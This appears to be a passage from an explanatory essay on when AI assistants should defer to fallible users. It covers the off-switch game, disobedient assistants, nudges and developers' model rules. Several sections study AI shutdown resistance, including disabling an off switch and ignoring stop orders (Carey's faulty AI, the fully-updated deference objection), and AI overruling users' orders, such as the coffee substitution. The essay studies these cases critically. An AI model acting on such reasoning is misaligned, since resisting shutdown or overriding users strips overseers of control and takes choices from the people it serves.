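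The choice is easier for norms than for individual requests, though. People can discuss a norm in public, before anyone is excited about buying a particular share, and can revise it when it works badly. A group can spend an afternoon deliberating about a norm, so the developer doesn't have to guess what reflection would produce. A few general norms are also easier to inspect than millions of private judgements about what each user would have wanted. Agreement matters less when a decision affects only one person. If Maya wants an assistant that trades at once and her neighbour wants one that waits, they can use different assistants.

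The AI also faces this choice when it applies a norm. A good assistant respects Maya's values above her immediate requests, but it first has to decide whether her values are the ones she expresses on Sundays. Following a procedure, such as telling her the odds, reminding her of what she said about retirement, and then acting on her answer, doesn't remove the choice, because the AI still has to decide when to ask. Asking while she is still reading the forum favours her present preference, and waiting until Sunday favours the more reflective one.

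## When an AI should follow a person who may be mistaken

Even if an AI asks Maya at a good moment, she may give a bad answer. She might turn down something she would have loved or approve something she will regret. Whether the AI should follow her anyway depends on how often she is wrong, how often the AI would be wrong without her, and how serious the mistakes are.

### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models this decision as a small assistance game. An AI aims to serve a person but is unsure whether some action would be good for them. It can act without asking, propose the action and let the person decide, or do nothing. Saying no to a proposal amounts to switching the AI off. An AI with a fixed objective has a reason to disable its off switch, because it can't pursue the objective while it is off. The paper examines whether uncertainty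 about the objective removes that reason.

Suppose the assistant could book Maya a non-refundable trekking holiday. It estimates a 60% chance that she would love it (worth +10) and a 40% chance that she would hate it (worth −10).

| What the AI does | Expected value |
| --- | --- |
| Books without asking | 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 |
| Does nothing | 0 |
| Asks, if Maya never errs | 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6 |
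| Asks, if Maya errs with probability e | 0.6 × (1 − e) × 10 − 0.4 × e × 10 = 6 − 10e |

Missing a good holiday or going on a bad one leaves Maya worse off by 10. The AI would be wrong 40% of the time if it booked without asking, so asking is better if she errs less often than that. Asking is worth 5 if she errs 10% of the time, but only 1 if she errs half the time.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that asking someone who never errs is always at least as good as the alternatives, and strictly better if the AI thinks the action could turn out either way. Even if the AI were 99% sure that Maya would love the holiday, booking would be worth 9.8 and asking 9.9. But it would gain from asking only if she erred less than 1% of the time. The more confident the AI is, the more reliable a person has to be for it to defer to them. This is sometimes the right result, as in the researchers' example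 of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which shouldn't let the toddler switch it off.

They also modelled people whose errors follow the Boltzmann model, and so become rarer as more is at stake. With β = 0.2, Maya would decide wrongly about 12% of the time when the holiday was worth 10 or −10 to her, and about 27% of the time when it was worth 5 or −5. If the AI's beliefs about the value form a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², then

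advantage of asking = σ² × S − |μ| × P(the person overrules the AI's best guess)

Here S is how strongly, on average, the person's approval responds to the action's real value. Asking is therefore worthwhile when the AI is very uncertain and the person's answers depend on what is good for them. If the answers were unrelated to what is good for the person, the AI would learn nothing useful from being overruled and would have no reason to allow it.

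*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game* (Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues, 2017) extended the result to any beliefs and any pattern of errors. For example, people may be better at recognising good proposals than bad ones. A user who clicks "approve" on everything accepts the bad holidays along with the good ones, so asking them is worth 6 − 4 = 2, the same as not asking.

Designers can't solve this by making the AI excessively uncertain. In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, an AI that was more uncertain than its evidence justified was more willing to defer but produced less value, especially when it had many options.

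### What the game leaves out

The AI has to estimate e. Suppose Maya errs 10% of the time but the AI thinks she errs 50% of the time. It books without asking, which is worth 2 instead of 5. If she errs 50% of the time but the AI thinks it's 10%, it asks her and gets 1 instead of 2. In this example, if the person errs at most half the time, wrongly asking loses at most 1, while wrongly acting alone can lose up to 4. An AI that is unsure of e should therefore lean towards asking. The smoker is an exception, because someone with a craving may choose wrongly far more than half the time.

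To estimate e, the AI also has to know what counts as an error. If Maya turns down the trek, she may be making a mistake, or she may dislike trekking. The AI can't tell which from her behaviour alone, as Armstrong and Mindermann proved. An AI that counted every disagreement as an error would decide that she was unreliable and stop asking her, so it would never find out that she had been right.

The game has no penalty for asking, but real users get tired of interruptions. If each question carried a penalty of 1, the AI should ask Maya only if she erred less than 30% of the time. The game also leaves out persuasion. An AI that described the trek attractively enough could get almost anyone to say yes, and it would then learn very little from the answer.

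*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) shows that an AI may not defer to a user who is only slightly unreliable. In one example, an AI thinks a hotel is worth somewhere between −10 and 90 to its user, with every value equally likely. Booking at once is worth 40 on average, and asking a perfectly reliable user first is worth 40.5. If her answers mislead the AI more than about 1.2% of the time, perhaps because she is deceiving herself, it does better to book without asking. Letting the AI hear her answer before it decides doesn't solve the problem, because if her answers were misleading 2% of the time, it would book even after she said no.

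One reply is that the AI is right to ignore answers that are probably mistaken. Neth accepts this if the AI started with reasonable beliefs about its user. But the off-switch game was attractive because it seemed safe even if designers got those beliefs wrong, since the user could always correct the AI. If the user is fallible, the designers have to get those beliefs right.

The 1.2% threshold is so low partly because a bad hotel does little harm. The user loses only 5 on average from a hotel she dislikes, and gains 45 from one she likes. If she lost 200 from a disliked hotel, the AI would do better to ask her as long as her answers misled it less than about a third of the time. Neth's more worrying example is a plan to stop climate change that would turn the sky permanently orange. An AI would probably ask first if it realised how much people might hate an orange sky, but if it badly underestimated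 this, it might not ask, and people would be able to object only after the sky had changed.

### When obedience costs value

*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) studies an AI that receives many orders from the same person, some of them mistaken. It compares an obedient AI, which carries out every order, with one that uses all the orders so far to estimate how much the person cares about each feature of the options, and then picks the best option under that estimate.

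Suppose Maya buys her groceries through an assistant, and her past orders suggest that she cares twice as much about taste as about cheapness. One day she orders a coffee that scores 3 for taste and 5 for cheapness, although another scores 6 for taste and 4 for cheapness. With those weights, the first is worth 2 × 3 + 5 = 11 and the second 2 × 6 + 4 = 16. The assistant concludes that she made a mistake, so it buys the second.

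Milli and colleagues prove that if the AI has the right model of the person and makes the best use of their orders, disobeying in this way is never worse on average than obeying every order, and is better unless the person always gives the best order. The AI eventually gains the most from disobeying people who often make mistakes, but it takes longer to learn what they want because their orders are poorer evidence.

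These results depend on the AI's model being right. In simulations with ten options to choose from, different mistakes had very different effects:

| Mistake in the AI's model | Effect |
| --- | --- |
| It omits features the person cares about | The AI obeys too little, and can do worse than if it always obeyed |
| It includes irrelevant features | The AI obeys more than it should, but still does better than if it always obeyed |

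Maya might, for example, order a coffee that costs more and tastes worse than another brand because she wants to support the cooperative that grows it. If the assistant assumes that people care only about low prices and good taste, no way of weighting the two would make her order the best choice. It will replace the coffee with another brand every week, however often she repeats the order.

A wrong β matters less, at least for an AI that acts on the single set of preferences that best fits the person's orders, because its choices are the same whatever β it assumes. A wrong β can change the choices of an AI that instead averages over all the preferences the person might have, although averaging is the best method when the model is right.

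The researchers also found a way for an AI to notice that its model of a person is missing something. The AI obeys the first ten orders and checks, for each one, whether it would have chosen the same option if it had seen only that order. If it often would have chosen differently, its model probably can't explain the person's orders, and it should keep obeying. In simulations, this check improved results when features were missing from the model and did no harm when they weren't. Milli and colleagues conclude that AI systems should eventually decide for themselves when to follow orders, but should err on the side of obedience until their models of people are better.

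Disobedience helps when a person slips occasionally, but an AI that took the smoker's daily orders as evidence that the smoker likes cigarettes would buy them, just as an obedient AI would.

### An AI that stops listening

An AI with a faulty model may also ignore an instruction to stop. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) gives an example in which a safe action is worth 1, while a risky one is equally likely to be worth 2 or −50, depending on what the person wants. There is a 10% chance that a programming error has flipped a sign, so that the AI scores the −50 as +54. The faulty AI takes the risky action whatever the person says, and it ignores an order to shut down because it calculates that obeying would lower its score. The person then loses 50 in 5% of cases, which is enough to make using the AI worse than having no AI.

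If the designers hard-code the AI to stop when told to, the person can order the safe action and shut the AI down if it does anything else, which makes the arrangement worth 0.9 on average. But this fails if the AI can avoid the situations in which the shutdown button works. Rewarding the AI for shutting down may lead it to shut itself down when nobody wants it to. Carey also warns that an AI that can detect only some kinds of error in its model will still resist correction of the others.

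The same thing can happen without a programming error if the AI thinks it has learned all it can. *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) describes this objection as a response by Yudkowsky's organisation to Russell's group at Berkeley. An AI in an assistance game defers because the person knows something it doesn't. Once it has nothing more to learn from them, it has no reason to defer, and an AI that expects to reach that point may resist being switched off before then.

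In Maya's case, the AI could disable its off switch, study her past holidays and then decide for itself. If it expects to be wrong only 5% of the time after studying them, this plan has an expected value of 5.5, compared with 5 for asking Maya, who errs 10% of the time. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that other sources of information could give an AI this incentive to disable its off switch. Maya benefits if the AI is right about its own accuracy, but if it is actually wrong 30% of the time, its decision is worth only 3 and she can no longer stop it.

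Permanent uncertainty wouldn't solve the problem. As Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out, an AI that can't learn any more about its reward function acts exactly as if it were certain of the average of the possible reward functions. It would still be uncertain about what Maya wants, but it would have no reason to ask her.

Defenders of assistance games can reply that Maya's protests are evidence too. If she objects strongly to something the AI was sure she wanted, it should suspect that its model is wrong and look for a better one. This is a good reply if the model did not predict her protests. But an AI may already have an explanation for them, such as that everyone complains before a trek, or that smokers say they want to quit only because they feel guilty.

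For this reason, it seems safer for an AI to stop whenever it is told to, even if it disagrees. It could still refuse other orders. For example, the AI could stop the booking whenever Maya told it to, but refuse to empty her pension to pay for the trip.

### Warnings, defaults and commitments

Besides following or overruling a person, an AI can help them make fewer mistakes. Suppose Maya would decide wrongly about the trek 45% of the time because she doesn't know how high it goes. Asking her would then be worth 1.5, less than booking without asking. If a short warning reduced her error rate to 20% and took up time worth 0.5, asking would be worth 6 − 2 − 0.5 = 3.5. Warning her and then doing as she says would be better than following her without a warning or booking without asking her.

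A warning is less useful to the smoker, who already knows that cigarettes are harmful. The AI could instead ask at breakfast what to do about orders placed at eleven, or change the default so that the weekly shopping includes cigarettes only if the smoker adds them. Defaults can have large effects. Brigitte Madrian and Dennis Shea (2001) studied an American company that began enrolling new employees in its pension plan automatically. Among employees with similar lengths of service, 86% took part under the new system and 49% under the old one, although both let everyone join or leave freely. Most of the new members also kept the low default contribution, so a poorly chosen default can lead people to save too little.

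A *commitment device* lets people restrict their own later choices. In a study by Xavier Giné, Dean Karlan and Jonathan Zinman (2010), smokers in the Philippines could put money into an account for six months, and would lose it if a urine test then showed they were still smoking. Only 11% of the smokers offered the account signed up. But smokers offered the account were about three percentage points more likely to pass a surprise test after a year than smokers who weren't, which is a large difference if it all came from the few who signed up.

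Instead of refusing to order cigarettes, an AI could let the smoker tell it at breakfast to wait an hour before carrying out any such order. The smoker, not the developer, would then have decided to give the breakfast preference more weight. The smoker might still object when the craving comes at eleven, and Bernheim and Rangel deny that choosing in advance proves that the earlier choice is the better guide. But an hour's delay is a much smaller imposition than a refusal.

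### The case for nudging and its critics

Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein make the best-known case for this middle course in *Nudge* (2008). They argue that steering people towards choices that make them better off by their own judgement is legitimate, as long as every option stays open and easy to choose. Some influence is unavoidable, because a cafeteria has to put something at the front of the counter and an employer needs some rule for people who don't fill in the form. Similarly, an AI assistant has to list Maya's options in some order. Thaler and Sunstein think it is better to choose an arrangement that helps people than to pretend to be neutral.

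Their argument is strongest for retirement savings, since many people say they want to save more but never start. Thaler and Shlomo Benartzi designed a plan in which employees agreed in advance to save part of their future pay rises and could leave at any time. At the first company to try it, 78% of those who received the offer joined, and their average saving rate rose from 3.5% to 13.6% over 40 months.

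The economist Robert Sugden replies that there may be no answer to what is best for people "by their own judgement", as in Joe's choice between cake and fruit. He also doubts that people who admit to eating too much cake are asking anyone to manage their diet. In *The Community of Advantage* (2018), he argues that people should have as much opportunity as possible to get whatever they want when they want it, even if their wants change. On this view, the AI should sell the smoker cigarettes at eleven. The AI then doesn't have to find a true preference, but it does little to help someone who regrets every cigarette.

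Mario Rizzo and Glen Whitman, in *Escaping Paternalism* (2020), argue that a planner rarely knows enough to correct people's errors. The planner would have to know how strong each bias is, how much it varies between people, and how it interacts with their other biases. Suppose an investor overestimates her likely gains but also worries too much about losses, and the two errors roughly cancel out. A warning that corrected only her optimism would make her turn down good investments. People may also have their own ways of coping. A smoker who allows himself one cigarette after lunch might abandon this rule if an AI took over the rationing. Rizzo and Whitman also fear that small interventions make larger ones seem reasonable. For example, once an AI is allowed to delay a person's decision by an hour, delaying it by a day might seem acceptable.

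The objection about knowledge applies less to an AI assistant, which deals with one person at a time and can ask what they want, than to a government, which usually has to set one default for millions. But an assistant that knows Maya well can also steer her more effectively, possibly towards whatever earns its developer the most money. Such steering is harder to justify for an assistant than for a cafeteria, because the assistant can ask her how she would like her options sorted.

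It is also unclear how much nudges achieve. Stefano DellaVigna and Elizabeth Linos (2022) examined 126 trials by two American organisations that design nudges for governments. On average, the nudges raised the share of people taking the encouraged action by 1.4 percentage points, compared with 8.7 points in studies published in academic journals. Many of these nudges were changes to letters and emails, and an AI that talks to someone every day might have much more influence.

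### What developers tell their models to do

Developers have begun to write rules about when their models should look beyond a user's request. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (January 2026) accepts reliance on Claude that "a person would endorse on reflection". Someone who asks for code, for example, may not want to learn to write it, but someone who has said they want to improve may need a different kind of help. Anthropic also tells Claude to avoid paternalism and respect people's choices, including ones it wouldn't make itself. These instructions are in tension, because Claude has to consider what users would want on reflection without substituting its own judgement for theirs.

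*Claude's Constitution* (Askell and Carlsmith, version on Anthropic's website) distinguishes helpfulness from "naive instruction-following" and from pleasing the user. Claude is meant to care about people's deep interests, but also to assume that users are "intelligent adults" who can judge what is good for them.

Anthropic doesn't require Claude to do whatever a user says, but Claude should never undermine legitimate human attempts to check or stop it, even when it is confident that it is right. Anthropic set this rule because training is imperfect and could have given Claude bad values without anyone noticing. The rule is a sensible response to Carey's faulty AI, because it doesn't depend on the AI's own estimate of who is mistaken. But Anthropic relies on training to instil the rule, and admits that Claude may not always behave as intended.

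OpenAI published a new version of its Model Spec, the equivalent document for its own models, on 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* says that models need to understand people's intentions and values as well as their specific instructions. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) lists the five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Supporting human agency means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. A new passage explains how models should use past conversations and memories as evidence of what someone wants.

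In Maya's case, the two sets of rules would probably lead to similar behaviour. The AI would tell her that the drug has only a 20% chance of working, then respect her decision about her own money. The rules might differ over someone who happily lets an AI write all their messages to people they are attracted to. That person might endorse the arrangement on reflection, which would satisfy Anthropic's test for reliance. But they might also get worse at writing such messages, which seems to count against the arrangement under OpenAI's value of human agency.

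Neither company's models follow these rules perfectly. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reports in *OpenAI更新《模型规范》* (2026) that OpenAI has said its current models don't yet fully reflect the new Spec. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) finds the new version close to the old one in philosophy and practice. He complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so don't teach a model what to do in hard cases. The smoker who asks for cigarettes after saying "help me quit" would be a more useful example.

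### The dispute over handing decisions to AI

In November 2026, AI executives argued in public about whether people should hand whole areas of decision-making to AI. Mills (2026) reported in the Axios article *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* that some Anthropic employees think humanity will, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent systems. Supporters of this view argue that once AI is demonstrably better than people at preventing disasters or curing diseases, refusing to hand over authority becomes irrational or even unethical. They give the example of self-driving cars, which they say people should use once the cars are safer than human drivers.

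Mills also quoted Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who had said in February that people would really want to "turn it over" to AI in "life-critical, safety-critical cases". But Amodei also said there would be "many cases where we do want to stay in charge", even if people made worse decisions.

Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote, "We should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI." OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said, "I want people to have the agency over the future." Neither named Anthropic. An Anthropic spokesperson told Axios that Amodei had often argued for human control, and that the company trains Claude not to undermine human oversight.

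Amodei replied the same day. Castro (2026), in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, quotes him: "I do not believe that we should 'surrender human free will'". He called it "absurd" to suggest that he did, and wrote that society should "never sacrifice legitimacy or self-determination at the altar of efficiency or ...". He thought the report had confused letting AI govern society with letting it complete a task, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. He also accused rivals of "vibes-based commercial and political positioning" for talking about human control without changing what they were building. Axios stood by its report. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to 'surrender' free will to AI* (2026) notes that he didn't address his earlier remarks.

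The two sides seem to disagree less than the headlines suggest. All three companies are automating more work, and none of the three executives publicly defends government by AI. The off-switch game also supports Amodei's distinction. Nearly everyone wants to arrive safely, and researchers can count crashes, so they can find out whether an AI or a human driver makes more mistakes. They can't count mistakes in government in a comparable way, because people disagree about what a good result would be.

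People may also value making a decision themselves, as Harsanyi argued. If choosing the holiday herself were worth 1 to Maya, asking her would be worth 7 − 10e, and the AI should ask her unless she erred more than half the time. Amodei's remark about people staying in charge even when they decide worse makes sense only if control has this kind of value.

The distinction is harder to apply to decisions that look like tasks but involve choosing between people's interests. In a 2024 essay that Mills cites, Amodei described a possible future economy in which AI systems distribute resources according to what they think makes sense to reward in people. He added that their judgements could be "derived from human values". Someone would still have to decide whose preferences count, and whether to use people's current preferences or the ones they would have on reflection.
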